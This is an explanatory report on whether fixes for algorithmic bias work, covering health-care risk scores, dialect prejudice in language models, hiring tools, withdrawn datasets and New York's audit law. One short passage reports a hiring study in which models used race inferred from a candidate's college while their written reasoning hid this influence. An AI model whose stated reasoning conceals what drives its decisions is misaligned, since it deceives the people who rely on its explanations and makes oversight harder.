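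IBM's withdrawal was the most complete of the three because it ended the service for every customer. Amazon and Microsoft could each drop their voluntary limits without breaking a law. Those limits also don't apply to other vendors that sell to police, such as Clearview AI.

Police continued to use face recognition and to make mistakes with it. By March 2026, at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the US had been linked to false matches, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. In one case, police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed the suspect wasn't pregnant.

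A fairer algorithm might not have prevented such an arrest. In many investigations, police set the software to return a fixed number of the most similar faces, with no minimum similarity score. It therefore returns candidates even when the suspect isn't in the database, and an officer has to decide whether any of them is the right person. Grother and colleagues point out that differences in the algorithm's false match rates don't matter in this setting, because every search for someone outside the database produces false candidates. The result depends on how well the officer compares faces, which NIST's tests of algorithms don't measure.

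## Does changing the model remove the bias?

Changing a model can remove most of a measured bias if the change addresses its cause. In the best-documented case, outside researchers and the company behind a health-care algorithm cut its bias by 84% in a trial. More than four years later, the lead researcher still couldn't tell whether the company was selling the corrected version. A fix that reaches users may still work only for the groups and tasks its developers tested.

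### Matching the repair to the cause

| Likely cause | Repair | What engineers change |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples of a group, or past decisions that were biased against it | Retraining with more or reweighted data | The examples, or how much each one counts |
| A model that does best on average by neglecting a smaller group | A constraint during training | The goal that training pursues |
| A score that means different things in different groups | Thresholds set after training | How scores become decisions |
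| A target that stands in badly for what the user cares about | A new prediction target | The outcome that the model predicts |

Reweighting makes some training examples count for more than others. Suppose a hiring model is trained on managers' past decisions, and the managers hired 100 of 200 applicants from group A and 35 of 100 from group B. If they had hired both groups at the overall rate of 45%, they would have hired 45 people from group B. Engineers therefore give each of the 35 hires from group B a weight of 45 ÷ 35, or about 1.29, and each of the 65 rejections a weight of 55 ÷ 65, or about 0.85. In group A, hires get a weight of 0.9 and rejections 1.1. The weighted hiring rate is then 45% in both groups, which makes signs of group membership less useful for predicting who gets hired.

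This assumes that bias caused the whole gap. If some of it came from real differences in suitability, the new model will be less accurate. Reweighting also adds no information, because the group still has only 35 people in the data. When a group is too small in the data, collecting more examples works better.

A constraint changes what the training process optimises. Engineers normally look for the model with the lowest average error. With a constraint of the simplest kind, they look for the lowest value of

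average error + λ × gap between groups

where λ is a number that the developer picks. Say one model has an error rate of 10% and a gap of 15 percentage points, and another has an error rate of 11% and a gap of 5 points. If λ is below 0.1, the first model wins, and above 0.1 the second does. Choosing λ therefore means deciding how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap. The formula also allows levelling down, since the gap shrinks just as much when the better-served group's errors rise. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025) proposes two repairs for the formula that sets payments to private Medicare plans, which account for more than $450 billion of spending a year. One is a constraint during fitting and the other an adjustment afterwards.

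Changing thresholds suits a deployer that can't retrain a vendor's product. If people in group A who score 60 have a 50% chance of doing the job well, and people in group B have the same chance at 52, then separate cut-offs at 60 and 52 hold both groups to the same standard. But the deployer has to know which group each person belongs to, and US employers can't lawfully set different cut-offs by race or sex.

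None of these three repairs helps much if the model is predicting the wrong thing.

### The algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied software that US health systems use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The researchers had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished, but they could see the algorithm's inputs, scores and prediction target, as well as the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

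The algorithm predicted patients' medical costs for the next year without using race. It was fair by one common standard, because patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs whatever their race. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8.

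Hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. All the patients had insurance, but some Black patients may have found it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, trusted doctors less, or received worse treatment from them. A model that predicts cost accurately will reproduce that difference. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) points out that an audit can miss this kind of error if it starts after someone has chosen what the model will predict.

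Giving the model more inputs may not help either. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows that when a model predicts a flawed stand-in for the true outcome, engineers should leave out any input that pushes the two in opposite directions. For instance, living far from a hospital might lower a patient's spending while raising their need for help.

To measure the disparity, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% came from this simulation and not from any model, though it is often quoted as the result of fixing the algorithm. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the year being predicted, which a hospital can't know in advance.

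The researchers then used the hospital's data to train three models that differed only in the target they predicted, and looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Target | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
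| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The patients selected this way accounted for a smaller share of total costs but almost the same share of avoidable costs, which are the costs these programmes can reduce.

Doctors' judgement raised the share of Black patients in the programme far less than a better prediction target would have. Among patients who joined, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, while picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

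A company can check whether a target is biased without much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method for comparing targets on data from the same case and found that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the total, was enough to identify the least biased target.

### Did the corrected version reach hospitals?

After finishing the study, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. The company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patient records and got the same result, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same risk scores. The two teams kept the same data, inputs and training process but switched the target to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

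This is strong evidence that a new target can work, because it comes from the company's national data and the researchers took no payment. But the teams ran the test on stored records, described the index as a first step, and hoped to include the improvements in a future version of the product.

In public, Optum said it appreciated the work but considered the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news story reproduced by the AI Incident Database. New York regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm wasn't discriminatory or stop using it, according to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*. Two US senators also wrote to large insurers.

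Obermeyer told a Senate Finance Committee hearing in February 2024 that it was "not totally clear" whether the company was still selling the original version or had moved to the rebuilt one (*Artificial Intelligence and Health Care*, hearing transcript). Several companies and public bodies had used similar algorithms in 2019, for decisions about an estimated 150 million patients a year. None of the companies had publicly disavowed them, and Obermeyer had seen no evidence that any of the algorithms had been withdrawn. His written evidence, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024), went further, stating that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied remained in use.

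Optum may have released the correction without announcing it. But nobody outside the company has published a follow-up audit of the current product, and there are no figures on whether more Black patients got help or became healthier. Hospitals can check for bias themselves without waiting for a vendor. Chicago Booth's *Holding Algorithmic Bias at Bay* describes an initiative that has worked with health systems since November 2019 to list the algorithms they use and check them for this error.

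There is even less evidence that other repairs in health care work outside the laboratory. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies published by November 2022. In 86% of them, the researchers reported that their repair had reduced bias, but each team chose its own measure of success and none tested the repair in real clinical use. Failed repairs are also less likely to be published. The count is rough, since the review lists the Optum study as one of two in which no effect could be observed, despite the 84% reduction.

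### Why repairs fail or fade

A repair can move the bias to a group that nobody measured. For example, engineers might constrain a hiring tool to select equal shares of Black and white applicants, and equal shares of women and men. With 100 applicants in each combination of race and gender, the tool could select 30 Black women, 50 Black men, 50 white women and 30 white men. Every group the engineers checked would have a selection rate of 40%, but the rate would be 30% for Black women and 50% for Black men. Obermeyer and colleagues compared only Black and white patients, so their trial doesn't show how the new index affected other groups. Less is also spent on the care of poorer and rural patients, so they probably gained too.

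Sometimes a repair removes the bias an auditor measures but leaves the underlying association in place. Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg's 2019 paper *Lipstick on a Pig* showed this in word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. In the original embeddings, "nurse" was closer to "she" than to "he". A popular repair made it equally close to both. Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words that were most strongly male or female before the repair and used software to sort them into two clusters by similarity. The clusters matched the old male and female lists for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the repair. "Nurse" was still close to other stereotypically female words, and a model trained on the repaired embeddings could learn the stereotype from them.

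The same thing can happen in a model that makes decisions. Ferrara points out that a model may favour a group because of one input and penalise it because of another, so that selection rates are equal even though people face different rules. Ferrara's test calculates how much each input contributed to each decision, then uses a second model to predict people's group from those contributions alone. If the predictions are better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently, even if selection rates are equal.

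Repairs can also fade because the population changes. Say the qualified people in groups A and B both score 60 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and a cut-off of 53.3 misses 25% of each. The employer then starts recruiting in a new region, where qualified members of group B have less familiar CVs and average only 56. The same cut-off now misses 39% of them, creating a gap of 14 percentage points even though the model has not changed. People may also change their behaviour in response to a system, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* warns that this feedback can amplify a bias. Little is known about how quickly real repairs fade. None of the 35 health-care studies followed a repaired model after release.

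### Dialect prejudice in language models

A language model has no single target to replace or cut-off to move. Developers train it on a huge body of text and then adjust its behaviour, partly by rewarding the answers that people prefer. They may therefore remove only the bias that people notice when they compare answers.

Training can teach a model to avoid negative statements about Black people without removing its prejudice against a dialect some of them speak. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found evidence of this in a 2024 study in *Nature*. They gave models texts in African American English and in Standard American English and asked what the writer was like, without mentioning race. The models associated African American English with negative traits and were more likely to assign its speakers to low-status jobs, convict them of crimes and sentence them to death. When the prompts mentioned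 race outright, the answers were comparatively positive. The gap between the two sets of answers was especially wide in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the newer models of the time, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, according to the summary in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026).

The training itself may be part of the cause. Developers usually collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which then scores the language model's answers. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) tested reward models on African American Language, another name for the dialect. The models were about 4% less accurate on it on average and often scored the mainstream version higher. More training with such a reward model could strengthen the prejudice.

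Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, retested the problem on three models released in 2024: LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model. They used 2,019 pairs of tweets, each with the same meaning in both dialects, and asked the models to rate every tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. They reported the results as an effect size:

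d = average difference in ratings ÷ standard deviation of the differences

When given one tweet at a time, all three models rated the standard versions as more articulate, with effect sizes of 0.59 to 0.69 (by convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large). The bias generally grew when the models were given both versions side by side, and DeepSeek-V3's average effect size rose by 52%. A recruiter who asks a model to rank candidates is also asking for a side-by-side comparison, so testing the model on one CV at a time may underestimate the bias.

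Naming the dialect in the prompt also tended to increase the bias in side-by-side tests. This seems to contradict the 2024 finding that models behave better when the subject is explicit, but Hofmann and colleagues had named people's race, while Kondapally and colleagues named only the dialect. Developers may have trained the models to be careful about race but not dialect. Tweets are also very different from job applications, and rating a tweet as inarticulate isn't quite the same as rejecting its writer.

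Kondapally and colleagues then retrained LLaMA-3.1-8B to give both versions of a tweet the rating it had originally given the standard version. The effect size fell for half of the traits when the model rated tweets separately, but the results were mixed when it saw them side by side. The improvement on the task it was trained on carried over only partly to a closely related one. Telling the models to be fair reduced the bias in most cases, but the benefit varied with the wording and from one run to the next.

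Some dialect bias appears only in a model's probabilities, not in its answers. A model might give two tweets the same rating, but with a probability of 90% for one and 60% for the other. Software that ranks people by the model's confidence would then put the second writer lower. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, found this hidden bias in judgements about housing, and warn that audits which read only the generated text will miss it. They also tested Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, which earlier work of this kind had left out. The bias varied with both the speaker's implied race and the prestige of the language variety, so a developer who corrected the bias only for the American dialect could leave Nigerian speakers no better off.

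### Hiring prompts and overcorrection

Telling a model not to discriminate is the easiest fix, but it can seem more effective in tests than it is. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, 2025) tested models including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on hiring decisions. In earlier studies with short, artificial prompts, an instruction to avoid bias was enough to remove it. Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups despite the instruction to avoid bias.

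The differences consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. This suggests that earlier efforts to remove bias had overcorrected, although the experiment couldn't identify the source of the preference. The models could also infer race from details such as a candidate's college, and their written reasoning gave no sign that this had affected the decision.

Karvonen and Marks got better results by neutralising the directions in the models' activations that corresponded to race and gender. The remaining difference was usually under 1% and always under 2.5%, even though they found the directions using simple artificial examples. An employer that can use a model only through a vendor's online service can't do this, so the vendor would have to.

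Image generators often depict nearly everyone in a profession as white or male. Google overcorrected for this problem in its Gemini chatbot. In February 2024, it stopped the chatbot from generating pictures of people after users got results such as racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. A test that only counted how many kinds of people appeared would have missed this error.

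### What to retest after an update

An update can unintentionally undo a repair, whether it retrains the model, changes the system prompt or brings in a new version of the vendor's underlying model. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), written partly by data scientists at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, proposes automating paired CV tests so that it is practical for employers to rerun them after every update. Language models write a set of neutral CVs, then add one signal at a time, such as age, gender or a disability.

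In a demonstration with 100 invented candidates and five jobs, every added signal passed the checks on scores and on who stayed on the shortlist. Two other checks, on how far candidates moved in the ranking and on the ranking's quality, gave borderline results. One of these results came from the neutral CVs, which had no added signal. Some warnings will therefore be noise, and a developer needs to know how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

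The failures described above suggest what else a developer should include:

- The original test, with new cases as well as the old ones, because a model may have been tuned to the old ones.
- Groups that the first audit left out, and combinations such as Black women.
- The task as customers actually perform it, with full-length prompts and with candidates side by side if the product ranks them.
- Indirect signals of identity, such as dialect or college, along with names and explicit labels.
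- Differences in either direction, so that an overcorrection counts as a failure too.
- Recent records of real users, including what happened to them, which can reveal both a change in the population and a badly chosen target.

The last of these is the hardest to get because the deployer usually holds the records. It is also the only one that would have revealed the error in the health-care algorithm, which predicted its target accurately for both groups.

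## Does revising a dataset reach the systems trained on it?

Most of the repairs described so far change one model at a time. Correcting a public dataset could improve every system trained on it, but only if each developer gets the new version, retrains on it and releases the result. There is little evidence that this happens. Hundreds of papers used two face datasets after their creators had withdrawn them, and companies often don't disclose what data they train their products on.

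### How a dataset becomes part of a product

When a team puts a dataset online, other researchers download it and sometimes repost it elsewhere. Some make derived datasets, for instance by cropping the photos, deleting wrong labels or adding new ones such as gender. At least 20 datasets incorporate Labeled Faces in the Wild, a popular set of news photos for testing face recognition, according to Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts*. Engineers also publish models pretrained on such datasets, which companies can adapt for their own products much more cheaply than training a model from scratch.

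Correcting a dataset doesn't automatically correct the copies people have downloaded or the models trained on it. If the original team deletes a photo, copies of it stay on other people's computers. What a model learned from the data is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and these don't change until someone trains the model again. The original team often has no list of who downloaded the data, and an engineer who adapts a pretrained model may not know which datasets it was trained on.

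A biased filter can spread even further than the images it selects, because people can reuse it to build other datasets. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) audits a model that rates how attractive pictures are. The model's makers used it to select images for LAION-Aesthetics, a dataset on which Stability AI trained early versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Others have used the model to choose images for companies' internal datasets, which a correction to LAION-Aesthetics wouldn't change.

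### Removing offensive labels from ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million labelled photos that played a large part in the rise of modern image recognition. Its makers took the categories from WordNet, a database of English words begun in 1985. They searched the web for pictures of each category and paid online workers to remove pictures that didn't match. The full dataset had 2,832 categories of people, some of them slurs.

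The maintainers audited these categories themselves. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) report that 12 graduate students flagged 1,593 categories, containing 600,040 images, because their labels were offensive or might cause offence, such as those for religion or sexual orientation. Of the other 1,239 categories, only 158 described something a photo can show. For example, nobody can tell from a photo that someone is a philanthropist, and the pictures labelled "Bahamian" mostly showed people in a traditional costume that Bahamians wear only on special occasions.

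The ImageNet team stopped downloads of the full dataset in January 2019. In March 2021 it released a version without 2,702 of the people categories (ImageNet, 2021).

The update didn't affect the part of ImageNet that engineers use most, a set of 1,000 categories chosen for an annual competition. Only three of those categories are people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), but models trained on the set can still be biased. Yang and colleagues cite research in which such models made mistakes that matched racial stereotypes, and studies that found most of the photos came from Europe and the United States. Deleting slurs from the full dataset doesn't help with either problem. The team had also planned a tool for balancing the photos in a category by gender, skin colour or age, but didn't mention it when announcing the 2021 update.

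Some users of the full dataset responded to the new version. *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (2021) describes models trained on the 2011 release, with all the original categories, and then a variant based on the 2021 release. If a developer says only that a model was "pretrained on ImageNet-21K", a customer can't tell which release was used. *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning* (2020) introduced a test built from the 2011 release. Its creators later compared the two releases and confirmed that all 5,000 categories in the test were still there, with the same images.

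Other datasets kept labels that ImageNet's team had flagged. Ten months after the team published its list of 1,593 flagged categories, *Large image datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) reported that at least 315 of them were in Tencent ML-Images, which also relied on WordNet.

### Withdrawing 80 Million Tiny Images

Prabhu and Birhane also examined 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset from MIT and New York University with labels from WordNet. They found slurs among its categories, and VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reports that nearly 2,000 images were labelled with the N-word. After the press covered the audit in the summer of 2020, the creators apologised and took the dataset offline permanently. They said it had too many images to check by hand, and that the images, at 32 by 32 pixels, were often too small to recognise. The Next Web (2020) reproduced their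 statement, in which they asked people to stop using the dataset and delete their copies.

The request was not binding and left open what to do about derived datasets. Two of these, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, are among the most common test sets in machine learning. CIFAR-10 contains only vehicles and animals, so it doesn't inherit the slurs, and withdrawing it wouldn't remove them. Someone has to check each derived dataset for problems it shares with the original.

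Withdrawing a dataset can also hinder further audits. A year later, in *Multimodal datasets* (2021), Birhane and Prabhu argued that closing a dataset after an audit is often a step backwards, because researchers lose access to it while the underlying problems remain. They preferred a stricter licence that would keep the data available for research. That would preserve the evidence, but it works only if people follow the licence.

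### Diversity in Faces and the people who hadn't agreed

IBM tried to reduce bias by adding data. In January 2019, after the Gender Shades audit, it released Diversity in Faces, a set of about a million photos from the photo-sharing site Flickr. *Diversity in Faces* (2019) describes ten ways of coding each face, covering features such as skin colour, symmetry and distances between parts of the face. IBM hoped other researchers would use these schemes to check how varied their own datasets were.

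In March 2019 NBC News reported that IBM hadn't asked the photographers or the people pictured for permission to use the photos in its Diversity in Faces dataset, according to Fortune's *Millions of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software* (2019). The photographers had chosen Creative Commons licences, which give others copyright permission to reuse a photo but don't cover the privacy of the person in it. Common tags on the photos included "family" and "wedding", according to *IBM Diversity in Faces*, a page by the researcher Adam Harvey. Santa Clara University's *Diverse Faces Diverse Lenses* recounts that NBC found it "almost impossible" to get a photo removed. IBM later deleted the dataset.

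Illinois residents sued IBM and four other companies under a state law on biometric data. The cases against IBM and FaceFirst ended by agreement, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google won theirs, according to Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies*. The courts found that neither Microsoft nor Amazon had used the Diversity in Faces dataset to train or improve its face recognition.

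The Microsoft case provides a rare record of what happened to individual copies. According to *Vance et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2022), a contractor and an intern each downloaded the dataset in February 2019. The contractor wanted to compare face recognition products but found that the photos didn't look like passport pictures. The intern needed several photos of each person and gave up on the set after looking through it for about half an hour. Microsoft later found a copy with the intern's data on a server in New York, but it couldn't confirm whether or where the contractor had stored the other one. The dataset's creator has little chance of tracing copies that a large company can't trace during a lawsuit.

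IBM at least knew whom to warn, because it had required researchers to fill in a questionnaire and had emailed each of them a link.

### What happened to two withdrawn face datasets

*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) provides the most detailed evidence on withdrawn datasets. It examines MS-Celeb-1M, a Microsoft collection of about 10 million photos of faces, and DukeMTMC, video footage of people on Duke University's campus. The creators took both offline in April 2019, after critics objected that the people in them hadn't consented and that companies tied to mass surveillance were using the data. The complaints were about privacy rather than bias, but copies of a withdrawn dataset survive in the same way whatever the complaint.

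The researchers listed datasets and models derived from each original, then collected papers that cited any of them. They read a random fifth of those papers to see what data each one used.

| After the withdrawal | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original still available | Yes, from other sites | No copy found |
| Derived datasets still available with original images | 5 | 2 |
| Online repositories still offering pretrained models | 20 | None found |
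| Uses in the sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |
| Uses through derived datasets or models | 43 | 72 |

Scaled up to all the papers, this comes to about 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 365 of DukeMTMC in one year. Removing the original datasets had little effect because most researchers weren't using them. For MS-Celeb-1M, pretrained models alone accounted for 26 of the 54 uses counted.

Some of the 2020 papers may describe work that began before the withdrawal. But the researchers didn't find every derived dataset, so they probably missed some uses. They also looked only at published research, so they didn't measure how many commercial products contain the data.

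The creators hadn't clearly told people to stop using the datasets. Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised in the student newspaper, but the dataset's own website simply disappeared. Only three of the 21 repositories with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M repeated its licence's restriction to non-commercial research.

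Use may have declined since. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports four projects on the code-sharing site GitHub using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, against the 21 Peng and colleagues found earlier. But the two counts aren't comparable, because the four came from a Google search for the dataset's name, while Peng and colleagues traced repositories from papers.

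Adding a warning to a dataset can be as ineffective as withdrawing it. In 2019 the website for Labeled Faces in the Wild added a notice that the photos lacked diversity and that nobody should use them to judge whether an algorithm was fit for commercial use. Peng and colleagues still found four commercial systems being advertised with their scores on the dataset. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024) reports more than 3,000 downloads of the dataset in one month, though some of those users may have had good reasons, since it was never withdrawn.

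### Cleaned releases of web-scale data

Image generators are trained on far larger collections. LAION-5B, from the German nonprofit LAION, lists links and captions for more than five billion images. Its creators advised against using it in deployed systems without careful checks for bias. The developers of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen have all disclosed training on parts of it, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025).

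In December 2023, the Stanford researcher David Thiel reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse images. LAION took the dataset down at once. It checked the links against lists from child-protection organisations, removed 2,236 of about 5.5 billion, and announced the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024 (LAION, 2024). Audits had also found hate speech in the captions of LAION's datasets, which matching against lists of known illegal images can't detect.

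LAION's release of Re-LAION-5B lets people with derived datasets compare it with the original and delete the same entries from their own, according to The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*. New projects have also started from the cleaned data, including *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), which has 19 million captioned images.

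Existing models were slower to change. When the cleaned dataset came out, Thiel called for developers to withdraw the "tainted models" as well, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway removed an older version of Stable Diffusion that same week, eight months after the original report. A correction for bias would probably spread even more slowly, because keeping a biased dataset is usually legal. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether it has spread. Stability AI, for example, describes the data behind a 2024 model only as "filtered publicly available data" and synthetic data, without naming a dataset.

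Recent evidence from text datasets is similar. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) looked for official corrections to EU laws in a public dataset used to train legal models. Of the 2,082 errors that could be checked, 1,989 (95.5%) were still there. A collection of scientific papers included about 12,200 that journals had retracted, and it didn't mention the retraction for 79% of them. An AI model did nearly all the reading, and Gracia co-founded a company that develops the measuring tool, so the counts should be checked independently.

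Gracia also found that a legal model trained on this kind of data did not prefer the uncorrected wording more often than the general model it was built from. An error in a dataset may therefore have little effect on a particular model, and so may removing it.

### Test sets made with consent

Some newer datasets avoid IBM's consent problem by recruiting people. Meta paid about 3,000 people to appear in the videos of Casual Conversations, released in 2021. In November 2025 Sony AI released FHIBE, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, and described it in *Nature*. FHIBE contains 10,318 photos of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories, who were paid, gave informed consent and can withdraw it later.

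FHIBE is mainly for testing, so it can be useful even if no product is trained on it. A developer can test a finished product on FHIBE's photos without knowing what data the product was trained on, much as the Gender Shades auditors did with portraits of politicians. But FHIBE has only about 24 people per country or territory on average, so a performance gap affecting one nationality would have to be large to be distinguishable from chance.

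A bad score on FHIBE leads to a fix only if the developer acts on it. Sony has said that its business units use FHIBE in fairness assessments, which is evidence of testing but not of changes to a product.

### What would make a revision effective

Developers need to record which version of a dataset they used. Each release should have its own name and a list of changes, and anyone who publishes a derived dataset or a pretrained model should state which release they used. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* proposes keeping such records for models in a form that software can search. A company could then find out within minutes whether a correction affects its products.

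The correction also has to reach people who already have the data. Peng and colleagues recommend that creators explain a withdrawal clearly and try to make it visible wherever derived versions remain available. They also suggest that conferences require researchers to check whether their datasets have been withdrawn. Registration would help, as IBM's questionnaire shows, but it misses people who get a copy from someone else. Labels inside the data are copied along with it. When Gracia showed models the original and corrected wording of a law side by side, they chose the corrected wording only 53% of the time. With dates and a label marking the correction, the four larger models chose the corrected wording at least 99% of the time. Those labels were in the prompt, so it isn't clear how well they would work in training data.

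A company that knows a dataset has been corrected may still decide that retraining costs too much. A contract or law could require it to test whether the correction matters for its product and, if so, to retrain or replace the model by a deadline. This requirement would have to cover suppliers of pretrained models, because their customers usually can't redo the original training. Regulators have sometimes gone further and ordered companies to delete models built on improperly obtained data.

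A company can retrain on a corrected dataset and still start from an old pretrained model that carries the same bias, so the last check has to be on the product itself. The company should repeat the audit that found the problem, testing both the old and the new version of the product.

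## Do laws that require bias audits lead to fixes?

New York City has required bias audits of some hiring tools since July 2023, but there is little evidence that the requirement has led anyone to fix a tool. The law doesn't oblige employers to act on a bad result. Few employers publish an audit, and the published audits rarely show whether a tool has changed. Some European laws require companies to respond to findings, but the one that covers hiring tools won't apply to those tools until December 2027.

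### What New York requires

Local Law 144 covers employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions in New York City. They can't use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a guidance page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

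The employer hires the auditor, who must have no financial stake in the employer or the product. Although the vendor is usually the only one who can change the model, it has no duties under the law. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) attributes this mainly to the limits of the city's jurisdiction, since few vendors are likely to be based there.

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and by combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates.

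That second measure can miss a disparity at the employer's cutoff. Suppose a tool scores equal numbers of people from groups A and B. The scores have the same bell-shaped spread in each group, but group A's average is a quarter of a standard deviation higher. About 55% of group A and 45% of group B score above the overall median, so the published impact ratio is 0.82. But if the employer interviews only the top 10% of scorers, it picks 12.2% of group A and 7.8% of group B, a ratio of 0.64.

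Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A tool is exempt, for example, if recruiters give its score and the CV equal weight, so two employers can buy the same product and reach opposite conclusions about whether they need an audit.

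Groves and colleagues blame industry lobbying for narrowing the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. A preprint of their paper, *Auditing Work* (2024), breaks down the 46 public comments on the final draft of the rules by source. Thirteen came from civil society organisations, including some of the paper's own authors, and at least 20 came from developers, employment platforms, audit firms and employment lawyers. Labour unions had little presence.

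The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.30 has complied and doesn't have to repair or stop using the tool, even though it fails the four-fifths rule. An employer can be fined $500 to $1,500 a day for using a covered tool without publishing its ratio, even if that ratio is 0.95.

According to Groves and colleagues, publishing audit results was supposed to inform job seekers and put employers' reputations at risk, while a new market for audits was supposed to spread better practice. They interviewed 17 experts and practitioners, many of them auditors, between July 2023 and January 2024, and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system. Even an informed applicant has little leverage, because refusing to apply wherever the ratio is poor mostly hurts the applicant.

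### Who publishes an audit

Researchers found no bias audit or candidate notice on the websites of most employers they checked. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports 14 audit reports and 12 notices among 267 employers, or about 5% and 4%, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*.

A longer search found more audits but had similar results. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours over 18 months looking for every audit published under the law. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on civil rights. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, one for each combination of tool and job. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit, although more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software, according to an industry report.

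These percentages don't measure how many employers break the law. Some tracking software only stores applications, and an employer may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its tool is exempt. Outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

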